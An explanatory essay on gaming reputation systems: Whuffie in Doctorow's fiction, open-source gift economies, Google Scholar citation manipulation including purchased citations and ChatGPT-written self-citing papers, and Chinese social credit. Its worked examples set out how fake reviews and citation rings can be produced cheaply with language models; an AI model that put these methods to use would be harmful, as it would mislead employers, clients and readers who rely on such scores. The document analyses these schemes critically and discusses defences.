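# How Reputation Systems Are Gamed, and What AI Agents Change for Societies That Would Run on Esteem

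## What reputation-based allocation is and how it can be gamed

A reputation system is a rule that turns what others say or do about a person or account into a score or standing, which then affects what that person or account receives. Examples include eBay seller ratings, credit reports, Uber ratings and, more loosely, the citation counts that help decide which scientists get jobs. Today these systems mostly help strangers in a money economy decide whom to trust. Some writers have imagined a much larger role for them in a post-scarcity society, where material goods are so abundant that price no longer needs to ration them. Some things would still be scarce, such as a doctor's attention, a table at a popular restaurant or the authority to run a school, and standing could perhaps decide who gets them.

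Reputation-based allocation depends on esteem, the good opinion that others hold of someone, which some philosophers treat as a good with an economy of its own. People who write about reputation often treat esteem and the score meant to record it as the same thing. But esteem rests on whatever people happen to know about someone, while a score records only a few things those people did, such as leaving a rating or citing a paper. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) defines reputation systems as mechanisms that produce a metric of reputation "for each identity within the system". An identity on a computer network need not be a person, and one person can hold many.

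Scores replaced personal knowledge because personal knowledge does not scale. In *Reputation in the Information Age* (2015), the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses lending as an example. Lenders in a small town know the borrowers, which works tolerably for insiders and badly for everyone else. Credit reports let people borrow from strangers halfway across the country, but they also let a thief break into the credit bureau's database and raise a score or steal somebody else's. Neither crime was possible when the lender knew the family.

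### Whuffie

The best-known picture of a society that runs on reputation comes from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003). Its future "Bitchun Society" has free energy, a cure for death and, instead of money, Whuffie, a number that anyone can look up about anyone else. Doctorow's friend Joey deVilla recalled in *"Down and Out" is out and about!* (2003) that Doctorow first used the word before the book, at a company called OpenCola, for a measure of reputation or "karma", which on websites usually means a running total of other users' votes on an account's posts.

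Nobody in the novel explains who computes the number. Doctorow explained a little more in *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies*, a March 2016 column for the science fiction magazine Locus. A set of unexplained network services polls the minds of people who know about someone and reduces their private views to a figure. The figure depends on who is looking, so the Whuffie I see for you reflects how much the people I respect respect you. When Julius, the narrator, looks up a rival programmer, he finds plenty of "left-handed" Whuffie, which comes from people who share few of Julius's opinions. He then finds to his dismay that the weighted score, which gives extra credence to people he respects, is also high.

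Doctorow gives no formula, but a weighted average would behave as he describes. Suppose engineers rate the programmer at 10 and historians rate him at 2. A viewer who gives engineers a weight of 0.8 and historians 0.2 sees a score of 8.4, while a viewer with the opposite weights sees 3.6. This design makes cheating harder, since praise from a thousand strangers adds nothing for a viewer who gives those strangers no weight. But a hotel has to give the room to one guest, so somebody must choose whose respect counts, a problem the novel does not address.

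The basics are free to all, whatever their Whuffie. As a student with almost no standing, Julius has a small climate-controlled place to sleep, free network access and as much food and drink as he cares to queue for, but he cannot get a restaurant table. When he falls from favour later in life, a stranger drives off in his car, claiming to have a more popular use for it. The hotel gives away his room, and a doctor tells him that he lacks the Whuffie to make a new treatment worth anyone's research time. Standing also confers authority. Volunteer groups called ad-hocs run the rides at Walt Disney World, and each group keeps its ride for as long as the public likes it better than the challengers. Unpleasant work gets done because people admire those who do it. Lightspeed, another science fiction magazine, pointed out that mopping toilets earns plenty of Whuffie and a life of leisure off shift.

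Julius defends all this by arguing that money was a rough measure of one's credit with friends and neighbours, which Whuffie measures directly. Under the old system, he says, a respected person without money would not starve, and a rich but hated person could not buy security. Early readers liked the idea. Doctorow's site, Craphound, quotes Ben Hammersley of The Guardian, who listed Whuffie among 25 promising "technologies and notions" and wrote that "the web runs on it".

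Whuffie is read directly from people's minds, so nobody can vote with an invented person or feign approval, but characters still game it by changing what real people know and feel. While Debra, the leader of a rival ad-hoc, evicts squatters from Disneyland in Beijing, she keeps up the group's Whuffie by having a colleague give children piggyback rides. When graduate students seize a sociology department in Toronto, the ousted professors turn their seminars into encounter groups to win approval, and nobody learns much. Debra also has Julius murdered (he returns from a stored copy of his mind) and rewards his friend Dan, who arranged it, with heaps of Whuffie from her whole team. Anyone who traces the gift finds an innocent reason for it, Dan's composure in clearing away the body. Debra then restores herself from a copy made before the plot, so an inspector would find no guilty memory.

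### Doctorow's case against it

Doctorow opens the 2016 column by admitting that Whuffie "would make a terrible currency". Doctorow's most serious criticism is that it accumulates with people who already have it. People who flatter, cajole or frighten others collect a great deal of it, and others then offer them chances to earn more. They give the speeches, take the credit when things go well and blame people below them when things go badly. Doctorow says money works the same way, since a rich donor who will never miss the gift gets a podium while a poor person who fosters a child gets almost no notice. Reputation may be worse, because a celebrated founder can ruin investors and promptly raise another fortune. One reader commented that a reputation system exists precisely to stop this. That is its purpose, but Doctorow would presumably reply that many people admire the bully. Doctorow gives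 no measurements, but each step of the mechanism is easy to recognise.

Doctorow also argues that reputation fails the textbook tests of a currency. It cannot serve as a unit of account, because nobody can price anti-fungal cream in respect, and it fails as a medium of exchange and a store of value. He is right, but a rule can allocate a scarce thing without being a currency, as queues, lotteries and elections do. Whuffie's failure as money would even offer some protection, since people have little reason to fake a score they cannot spend or sell.

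Convertibility is how far a reputation score can be exchanged for money, jobs, access or power. Whuffie in the novel is not for sale, but it is extremely convertible, since people can use the same score to get a dinner, a car, a doctor's time and a theme park. Real scores are usually narrower. *Attacks and Defences*, a textbook chapter on trust, ties reputation to "a very specific context", and a good record as an eBay seller does not get anyone a hospital bed. A society that used reputation to allocate everything scarce would have to make it highly convertible, which would increase the reward for faking it.

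The column's strongest example is the long con. Doctorow writes that an eBay swindler can sell unremarkable goods at fair prices for years, gather glowing ratings, then list a batch of expensive items, pocket the buyers' money and disappear. Most sellers are honest without a score, he argues, and an ordinary complaints line would catch the clumsy crooks, so the system fails at the one job that matters, stopping patient swindlers. Doctorow gives no figures for how often this happens, and he leaves out the benefit that the swindler had to deliver the goods during those years. A good rating acts as a bond that the seller forfeits by cheating. It deters theft as long as it is worth more than the largest haul available, but not when a seller can suddenly list goods worth far more. That suggests capping what new or small sellers may list, which is less drastic than giving up on ratings.

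People can also use scores to attack others. Doctorow's example is Peeple, an app announced in September 2015 that would have let users rate other people from one to five. A hostile crowd could have wrecked someone's career with many one-star ratings. After an outcry, the founders promised that people could opt in and censor their own bad reviews, which Doctorow observed would have made the ratings useless. Reputation systems therefore face a dilemma, because accepting criticism from anyone exposes innocent people to attack, but letting people delete criticism removes the information that ratings are meant to provide.

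### Gift economies

Whuffie is fictional, but the idea behind it has a serious history in writing about gift economies, communities in which people give work away and gain standing in return. The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case in *Homesteading the Noosphere* (Raymond, 1998). He described how programmers compete for prestige by giving time and creativity to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. In the chapter *The Hacker Culture as Gift Economy*, Raymond argues that people compete for status everywhere, and that the form of the contest depends on how scarce the necessities are. Under a command hierarchy, status comes from access to force. Where people trade, it comes from control of things to use or exchange. Gift cultures arise where survival goods are so plentiful that piling them up impresses nobody, and status comes from what people give away.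 Raymond's examples include the potlatch feasts of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest and the philanthropy of millionaires. Open-source programmers have enough disk space, bandwidth and computing power, so their only remaining measure of success is reputation among their peers.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom had reached a similar view of science in the 1960s. Researchers give their findings to journals, usually without payment, and colleagues give them recognition in exchange for access to those findings. On this account, recognition is the primary reward in science, and salaries and grants mainly reinforce that system. Later, *The Hi-Tech Gift Economy* (1998) treated the gift as the main way universities already organised labour, and Danco (2025), in *Innovation takes magic, and that magic is gift culture*, presented open source as a third way of building things, beside companies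 and markets.

The theory has two limits that affect whether a whole society could work this way. First, shame and honour can steer people only in small, connected communities that keep track of everyone's standing, as the Lightspeed essay observed. 250bpm's *Gift vs. Reputation in OSS*, a reply to Raymond, noted that reputation was easy to follow when open source was small enough for everyone to know everyone. Larger communities need scores, which can be gamed. Second, Raymond's list of what programmers have in abundance includes storage, bandwidth and computing power, but not the time of the people who must read and judge each gift. Raymond also conceded that abundance does not determine how a gift culture behaves. Groups that cracked commercial software used the same networks and also gave things away, but they hoarded their methods, while open-source programmers shared theirs.

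### Four attacks

Hoffman and colleagues classified attacks by the system component they target. Sorting attacks by what the attacker fabricates or manipulates is more useful for comparing systems as different as science and social media.

- False identities. One person runs many accounts that pose as independent people. Such an account is a sockpuppet, and gaining influence by running many at once is a Sybil attack, about which computer scientists have proved some formal results. Example: a shop owner opens thirty accounts and reviews the shop from each.
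- Fake contributions. Someone produces work to raise a score, with little or no value to anyone. Example: a programmer sends hundreds of trivial corrections to other people's projects to fill out a public record.
- Persuasion or flattery. Real people give real approval for reasons other than merit, and payment is the blunt form of it. Example: Debra's piggyback rides.
- Damage to a rival's name. The attacker lowers someone else's score and leaves their own alone. Example: a crowd gives a competitor one star.

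Real schemes often combine these tactics. Swindlers who want many storefronts for a long con first need false identities. They then farm reputation, which means building it up in bulk to use or sell later.

### When faking pays

A simple inequality covers most of these cases. Faking pays when

V > A + C + p × L

where V is the value of the standing to the faker, A the cost of the accounts, C the cost of the content they post, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. Convertibility enters through V. A score that buys nothing is worth only the vanity of holding it.

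Suppose an online directory ranks freelance illustrators by their reviews, and a place on its front page brings in $2,000 of extra work. An illustrator needs 50 accounts and 200 reviews to get there by faking them. The directory and the figures below are invented, and the "with AI" column assumes that a language model writes the reviews and keeps the accounts looking active.

| Term | Without AI | With AI |
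|---|---|---|
| Accounts (A) | 50 × $5 = $250 | 50 × $3 = $150 |
| Reviews (C) | 200 × $8 = $1,600 | 200 × $0.10 = $20 |
| Expected penalty (p × L) | 30% × $3,000 = $900 | 20% × $3,000 = $600 |
| Total cost | $2,750 | $770 |
| Value of the front page (V) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Does faking pay? | No, by $750 | Yes, by $1,230 |

Most of the change comes from the cost of content, which was the largest cost and is now close to zero. Accounts get only a little cheaper, because a model can keep up a persona but still needs a phone number or an identity document if the site requires one. The chance of getting caught could rise or fall, because reviews that share no copied phrases are harder to spot, but the directory can also use AI to look for them. The loss from getting caught stays the same as long as the reputation belongs to a real illustrator with a business to lose. It drops towards zero when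 the reputation belongs to a disposable account, or when the scheme is an attack on a competitor and nothing links the accounts to the person behind them.

The directory could make faking unprofitable again in three ways. With the other AI-era costs unchanged, it could catch more than 61 percent of schemes or raise the price of an account above $27.60. Proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to one real human, is meant to raise that price. The directory could also make the front page worth less than $770, which would work against every kind of cheating but defeat much of the purpose of having a front page.

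AI also lowers the cost of earning the same standing honestly. Open Path's *fueling open source with vibes and money* (2026) argues that AI coding tools let competent developers make contributions they would never have found time for, and cites an engineer who rebuilt a large web framework in a week. If AI tools let the illustrator earn those 200 reviews with $600 worth of extra work, faking them for $770 makes no sense. A client would also learn less from the reviews than before, because they would reflect less effort. Dave Paola raises that worry in *What happens to a gift economy when the gift gets cheap?* (2026), an essay rereading Raymond that he offers as a hypothesis. Which of the two costs falls faster will differ from system to system and probably depends on how closely anyone checks. Unlike real work, a fake only has to pass the check, so the cost of faking will fall furthest in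 systems that barely look at what people submit.

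## Citation counts: bought citations and AI-written papers

The scientists Hagstrom described gave their findings away and received recognition from colleagues in return. The most visible form of that recognition is the citation, an entry in a paper's reference list that credits someone else's work. Adding a citation takes almost no effort, but citations used to be informative because a person had to write a paper and persuade a journal to print it before they could cite anybody. Databases now count citations, so a dean who knows nothing about soil mechanics can compare two soil engineers by their totals.

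Higher citation counts can help researchers win promotions and grants. *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026) reviews research on how universities use these metrics and reports that about 92 percent of the promotion policies in one analysis refer to citation-based indicators. Other work in the review links higher scores to larger grants. Researchers respond to these incentives. Civil engineering professors in Italy, for example, cited themselves notably more after the country introduced an accreditation scheme that relied on citations.

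Elite universities count citations too. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten top-ranked universities for *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), which the journal Scientific Reports published under another title in 2025. Most of the 574 who replied consider citations when they judge candidates for jobs or promotion. Of those, more than 60 percent get the figures from Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for academic work, more than from all other sources combined. Fewer than 2 percent of the academics answered, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but the promotion policies also indicate that citations count.

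Specialists who know the work do not simply follow the metrics. Smarsly's review found that fewer than half the winners of prizes from leading civil engineering societies rank at the top by those metrics. Faked metrics are therefore most useful for impressing people who will not read the papers.

### How the h-index works

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. It is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone with a single paper and 5,000 citations has an h-index of 1, while someone with 20 papers at 20 citations each has an h-index of 20. Google Scholar profiles show the h-index beside total citations and the i10-index, the number of papers with at least ten citations.

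Suppose a lecturer has eight papers with a total of 85 citations. Four papers have at least five citations each, a fifth has four, and the rest have fewer, so the lecturer's h-index is 4. The lecturer then uploads four short preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for peer review) that cite two of the old papers.

| Paper | Citations before | Added by the preprints | Citations after |
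|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **h-index** | **4** | | **6** |

Six citations raised the total by 7 percent and the h-index by 50 percent, because the lecturer put them on the fifth and sixth most-cited papers, where they would raise the h-index. An honest reader has no reason to single out those two papers.

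The lecturer needed four preprints because one document adds at most one citation to any given paper. This limits the effect of a few documents, as Smarsly showed in a test on their own profile. Another researcher published two papers, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited Smarsly's work 50 and 75 times. Smarsly maintains that both papers meet academic standards and had scholarly reasons for the citations. After Google Scholar indexed the first, Smarsly's total rose from 2,555 to 2,615, and after the second it rose from 2,629 to 2,715. The h-index stayed at 27 throughout. Raising it takes many citing documents, which language models make easy to produce.

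The cheapest way to inflate citation counts is for an author's own papers to cite each other. If an author has n papers and each cites all the others, every paper has n − 1 citations and the author has an h-index of n − 1. Twenty papers produce 380 citations and an h-index of 19.

### Before language models

In 2010, the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented an author named Ike Antkare (read aloud, "I can't care"). He used SCIgen, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that strings together random computer science jargon, to write about a hundred papers that cited one another. Google Scholar indexed them, and Antkare reached an h-index of 94. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, counts Antkare among the most highly cited scientists of all time.

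Two years later, a group of Spanish researchers showed that SCIgen wasn't necessary. They copied text from a website, added some figures, ran the result through Google Translate and posted six documents by a fake author on their university's domain. According to Science Surf's *How to Game Google Scholar H Index*, this took less than half a day and produced 774 citations spread over 129 papers, which is the total if each document cited all 129.

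The Scholarly Kitchen's *Gaming Google Scholar Citations Made Simple and Easy* (2012) explained why a paid database might resist gaming better than Google Scholar. Thomson Reuters sold its citation data to universities and funders, so it had a commercial reason to keep the data clean and punish cheats, whereas Google gave its version away. Other databases had weaknesses too. In 2023 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues found extra citations, invisible to readers of the papers, in the metadata that publishers send to Crossref, a registry of scholarly records. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) reported that these citations inflated counts on services that use that metadata but not on Google Scholar, which reads the PDFs.

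Real people can also trade citations through citation rings, in which researchers agree to cite one another, or editors and reviewers press authors to add references. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, examined a professor in China who rose from obscurity to the top ranks of his field in less than a decade. Reviewers on papers he edited often suggested adding citations to his work, and in some years he gained more citations than Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Rings are hard to prove because colleagues in a small field also cite each other for good reasons. Employers sometimes apply pressure too. Retraction Watch's *Editor-in-chief resigns amid probes of alleged citation manipulation, data errors* links to its report on a 2022 memo in which staff at Prince Sultan University in Saudi Arabia were told to help the university's standing by citing its research.

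Paper mills are companies that fabricate research manuscripts and sell them, or sell places on their author lists, to people who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* puts their suspected output at more than 400,000 papers in 20 years and their income at tens of millions of dollars a year. Estimates of their share depend heavily on the method. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* gives 2 percent of all journal submissions, and *Beyond genuine collaboration* gives 3 to 15 percent of the biomedical literature.

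Paper mills cite their own products, so a customer who buys a paper may get some citations with it. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers that journals retracted in 2022. More than 90 percent came from three Chinese mills, which cited one another heavily. The damage also reaches people outside academia. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reported on nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

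Paper mills once paid people with PhDs to write, and *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, says that AI now writes some of the papers. Customers can now use AI themselves. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, suggests that authors no longer need to pay someone to write for them, so mills are turning to packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. Mills can still sell these because a language model cannot by itself supply fifty citations from other people's papers in established journals.

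### Fifty citations for $300

Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to know whether such packages were real or a scam on the buyers. To find likely customers, they followed co-author links from two of their own Google Scholar profiles until they had about 1.6 million profiles. They kept the 1,016 established authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in one year, with the jump making up at least a quarter of the author's total. In 114 cases a single paper cited the author at least 18 times, which put it in the top 0.1 percent of that group.

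The team compared five of the most extreme cases with ordinary researchers of similar age, field and output. Scopus, a database that indexes only journals its reviewers have approved, lacked 96 percent of the suspicious authors' citations from their peak year, against 43 percent for the ordinary researchers. Many of the citing papers had little substance. One was two pages long with a single reference in its text, but its bibliography listed 29 works by the same suspicious author. The ten papers that cited another suspicious author most each listed the same 45 of that author's works. The h-index formula explains this pattern, since 45 papers that all cite the same 45 works are enough to produce an h-index of 45.

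Next they invented a scientist at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under that name. Once the papers were on three preprint sites, Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, enough to rank 36th among the platform's most cited researchers in "Fake News". Twenty papers that each cited the other 19 would produce the same figures, although some of the citations Google Scholar counted went to papers that the team had listed but never written.

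The team then bought citations itself. One account that had boosted a suspicious author on ResearchGate, a social network where researchers upload papers without peer review, led to a website offering an "H-index & Citations Booster" service. A vendor on WhatsApp quoted $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team paid $300, and the 50 citations arrived within 40 days in five papers. Four of the five appeared in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Other authors' names also recurred in these papers' reference lists, so the vendor was probably filling several orders at once.

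This proves that citations are for sale, but it doesn't show how many people buy them, because the team chose its five cases for being extreme. The team also tried a wider measure, with suggestive results. The citation concentration index, or c²-index, is the largest n for which n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Multiplying it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers gives an adjusted score. Among scientists in an older database of more than 200 million papers, 485 scored 5 or higher. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, and all four scientists the team picked from public scandals scored above 5. The team stresses that a high score alone does not establish misconduct, and a pioneer in a small field could conceivably earn one.

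The price of citations may be falling. Richardson found an advertisement from April 2025 that offered 100 citations for $300, half the price per citation that Ibrahim's team had paid, though two sellers are too few to establish a trend. Some of that seller's citations came from two fake journals with 385 distinct articles between them. One article, supposedly from 2015, discussed ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022. Another, on the design of concrete foundations, had 25 references, 10 of which were to literary criticism by a single author.

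A few hundred dollars is trivial compared with the value of a promotion, so whether buying citations is worthwhile depends mostly on the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Buyers have an unusual defence, because anyone can cite a researcher's work without being asked to.

### Five accounts on ResearchGate

*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) studies the suppliers of fake citations. It began when a team member at Maastricht University found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely listed them as an author. The co-authors did not exist at their supposed institutions, and the text was fluent nonsense. The team traced the paper to five ResearchGate accounts with invented names and what looked like AI-generated profile pictures, and collected the 2,988 papers those accounts had uploaded.

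Roughly 1,000 of those papers seemed to exist to raise citation counts, and the others probably served as cover. Some were genuine older papers with long author lists, which the accounts apparently re-uploaded to claim a share of the credit. From 2022, the accounts also posted several new papers a month, often with untraceable co-authors and file names that differed only by a number. The seller was building reputations for its own fake accounts as well as for its clients.

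To find the clients, the researchers looked for groups of papers with identical reference lists, which should almost never occur by chance, even among papers on the same topic. They found 240 such groups and calculated what share of each cited person's ResearchGate citations came from them. The highest share was 81 percent, but that author had only 27 citations, 22 of them from the groups. A more telling case is an author with 436 citations, 224 of which (51 percent) came from the groups. Neither figure proves that the author paid, and the researchers think sellers add bystanders to the lists as camouflage. The accounts' operators remain unknown.

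Another weakness is that the team captured only about a quarter of the references and citations, because ResearchGate loads its pages in pieces. Two lists that match in the captured part may differ in the rest, and the team may have missed other suspicious references. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on a network of almost 35,000 physics papers and found 309 groups. Per paper, that is about a ninth of the ResearchGate rate, and most of the physics groups were small. The physics data is also incomplete because it leaves out citations to papers outside the network, which creates accidental matches. Small groups are therefore weak evidence of coordinated boosting in either dataset, and the case for it rests on the larger groups, which were much rarer in physics.

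Another case shows why it is dangerous to punish whoever benefits. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a reworded copy of her own preprint under six invented names, with irrelevant references added. She and two colleagues traced 15 such fakes on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier. The two researchers who appeared to gain most denied involvement and said they had asked for removals themselves. In Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, one of O'Brien's co-authors, Grischa Liebel, pointed out that someone could automate this to give a colleague fake citations. If a database suspended every author with suspicious citations, people could easily get a rival suspended.

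### Generated papers as citers and as authors

Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tested how little a citing paper needs to contain. They had noticed a cluster of thin, near-identical papers on AI and computer security, many of which cited the same few people. They had ChatGPT write a paper on digital forensics, gave it fictitious authors, added references to at least three of the suspect papers and uploaded it to ResearchGate. The site required one author to match an existing profile, so they gave an invented author the uploader's surname. They stated on the title page and the last page that AI had generated the paper for an experiment.

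Within 24 hours the citation counts of the suspect papers had gone up, and the test paper was still online when the result was written up. The write-up calls the experiment controlled, but it used one paper on one platform, with no comparison paper without the references, and the write-up concedes that other factors may have influenced the counts. The result is still hard to dismiss, because Ibrahim's experiment with a fictional author had already shown the same thing on a larger scale. The new test also shows that the citations were counted despite two disclaimers that would have stopped a human reader at the title page.

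In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) tested whether an AI author could earn recognition from others. They created an author named Rachel So and gave her a Google Scholar profile. Between March and October 2025, AI tools wrote more than ten papers for her, mostly on AI and academic publishing. Each paper stated that she "is an AI scientist". Journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found them.

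Rachel received very little recognition. Her first documented citation came in August 2025, from a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university, and her creators describe her record since then as modest. That same month PeerJ Computer Science invited her to review a manuscript, apparently without realising what she was, and her creators declined. They chose not to tell the editor, and they think the student who cited her probably did not know either, since only her papers, and not her profile, disclosed that she was an AI.

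The invitation is the more worrying result, since it gave an AI author a chance to judge other people's work on the strength of a few web pages and a plausible profile. The citation shows less, because Rachel's papers disclosed their origin and had only months to attract readers, and a system stronger than the 2025 models her creators used might do better. Still, hardly any strangers found her papers useful enough to cite, while Ibrahim's invented scientist had 380 citations because the same people wrote both the papers and the references to them.

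### References to papers that do not exist

AI has also corrupted reference lists without anyone intending to game them. Language models sometimes invent references, attributing nonexistent papers to real researchers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which he described to the journalist 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Topaz says the audit does not establish the cause, but notes that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new chatbots would have started to appear. He took up the subject after an AI tool inserted a fake reference into a commentary he wrote and his checks missed it.

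An invented reference can raise someone's h-index only if the supposed author exists and a database counts it. But papers that contain invented references may also distort the distribution of esteem through their genuine ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that the genuine references in such papers leaned towards authors who were already more productive and more influential than those cited in closely matched papers. The finding is only suggestive. If it holds, then even without cheating, AI tools are reinforcing the tendency Doctorow complained of, in which people with standing collect more of it.

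### What platforms and publishers did

Google has done the least. After the press reported in 2024 that Richardson and a colleague had briefly made a cat named Larry the world's most cited cat, with an h-index of 12, Google removed the cat's citations within a week but gave journalists no comment. By May 2025, Richardson wrote, it still had not removed any of the purchased citations from fake papers that he had exposed a year earlier. Little seems to have changed since. Google Scholar indexed both of Smarsly's papers from a web page in the summer of 2025, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that match no real publication.

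Preprint servers vary in how strictly they screen papers. Ibrahim's team could not open an account on arXiv, the largest server for physics and computer science, because it required an institutional email address or another scientist's endorsement. The blog Chuniversiteit reports that arXiv has since announced one-year bans for people it catches submitting AI slop. ResearchGate accepted the same 20 fake papers instantly. Authorea and OSF took two days to accept them, and Authorea deleted them two weeks later. PhilPapers, a philosophy index, removed every article from Richardson's two fake journals within a week of his post, and SSRN eventually took down all 15 reworded papers.

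Google Scholar went on counting citations from the papers that Authorea had deleted, so the fictional author kept the credit. In Ibrahim's study, 32 percent of the articles that cited the five suspicious authors were no longer on the servers that had hosted them. A cheat could upload a paper, wait for Google Scholar to index it, then delete it and keep the citations.

Publishers have acted most forcefully against paper mills. Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspect papers and closed 19 journals after it bought the publisher Hindawi. Publishers have also begun to retract papers over invented references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the journal PNAS withdrew a commentary in July 2026 after most of its dozen or so references, which had been formatted with Microsoft Copilot, could not be traced. The Science journals now check references automatically and had found no fabricated ones in their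 published papers. These checks cost little, and in late November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". But when Topaz's team ran its audit, 98.4 percent of the affected papers had neither a correction nor a retraction.

Checking that a reference exists won't catch bought citations, because they point to real papers by real people. An editor has to judge whether the reference belongs, which requires reading. Readership figures might help. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles in which the suspect papers had unusually many citations and few readers. But paper mills can probably inflate readership figures by generating page views.

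The same problem affects the c²-index, which Ibrahim and colleagues want databases to publish. It detects sellers who put dozens of citations to one client into each document, as they did when every document took money or effort to produce. A seller with a language model can spread the same citations across hundreds of documents, one or two in each, and vary the reference lists so that no two match. Theoretical computer scientists have tried to reduce the volume of papers with limits on submissions, and others have proposed new venues, such as the MagMell publishing network.

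Al-Sinani and Mitchell would stop counting citations from unfiltered preprints. That would have stopped Antkare, the Spanish experiment and the 20 papers on fake news, though not the 50 citations from journals. It would also hurt honest researchers. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which selective databases cover unevenly, and even the ordinary authors in Ibrahim's comparison had 43 percent fewer citations on Scopus. Richardson would go further and have Google remove citation metrics from profiles and subject rankings. Google could do that quickly, and papers would be as easy to find as before. Universities would then have to rewrite the promotion policies that require the metrics, or buy the metrics from a database with better safeguards.

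## Chinese social credit: points and blacklists run by officials

Chinese social credit is a loose collection of government programmes meant to reward trustworthy people and companies and penalise the rest. A court, a clerk or a village record-keeper usually has to write a deed down before it counts, whereas anyone who can upload a file can change a score on Google Scholar.

### No single score

China has several separate social credit systems. It has no single national score, and the original plan did not include one, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from the Berlin research institute MERICS. News reports have nevertheless often described a three-digit score that AI-powered cameras raise and lower in real time for 1.4 billion people. Part of the confusion comes from a 2014 government blueprint, which promised to make it difficult for the discredited "to take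 a single step". Many people also mistake Sesame Credit, a commercial score that the technology company Alibaba runs, for a government score.

| System | Who runs it | What a bad record can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and government agencies | Flights, fast trains, public tenders |
| Company records | Government agencies, which publish many of them on a website called Credit China | More inspections, lost tenders |
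| City point schemes | City governments | Usually only perks, but in some cities subsidies and public jobs |
| Bank credit reports | The central bank | Loans |
| Commercial scores | Companies such as Alibaba | Perks from the company |

Most punishment comes through blacklists. In the government's 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, about 0.5 percent of the cities' population. Between 70 and 90 percent of the listings were for refusing to obey a court judgment despite having the means. By the end of 2018, the authorities had stopped such defaulters from buying 17 million airline tickets and 5.4 million high-speed rail tickets, according to South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*. Blacklists don't separate minor offenses from serious ones, so a company that failed to pay a 600-yuan fine (about $85) has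 appeared on the same list as firms that defaulted on billions.

Most city point schemes are much milder. In *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, Chen and Grossklags (2025) found 56 local schemes for scoring individuals. Most advertise rewards, such as library loans without a deposit, and often mention no penalty for a low score. MERICS compared such schemes to airline loyalty programmes and reported that only about 5 percent of people in Xiamen had activated their accounts. Schemes that combine rewards with real punishments are rarer. *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports 19 among about 330 cities.

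### How Rongcheng scores its residents

Rongcheng, a small city on the eastern tip of Shandong province, has the best-known of the stricter schemes. Every adult starts with 1,000 points, and the total determines a grade from AAA down to D. According to a press report in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing file (2018), an office of eight people ran the scheme for 740,000 adults. People lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, given for a heroic act or for helping one's family through unusual hardship. The office's deputy director said that anything affecting the score "needs to be backed by official facts".

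In the villages, those facts came from people like Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in Jiakuang Majia, whom the South China Morning Post followed on her rounds. She wrote down good deeds with pen and paper and added up everyone's points once a month on an old calculator. One villager earned two points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop. Another earned 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan, and two others earned 10 each for having a son in the army in Tibet. At the rate for installing the hoop, a villager would have to work 15 eight-hour days to earn as many points as the television did, and five days to match those for a son in the army.

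High scorers in the village received rice, cooking oil and cash. Across the city, a AAA grade brought a free medical check-up, 30 cubic metres of free water, 300 yuan off the heating bill and better terms on bank loans. People with a D lost access to government subsidies, public jobs and tenders. But few people the newspaper met in the city centre had heard of their score. Liu Huayang, who sold cooked meat, had won five stars under his market's own credit scheme. "My face is the best credit," he said. He thought little of the stars because his customers already knew him.

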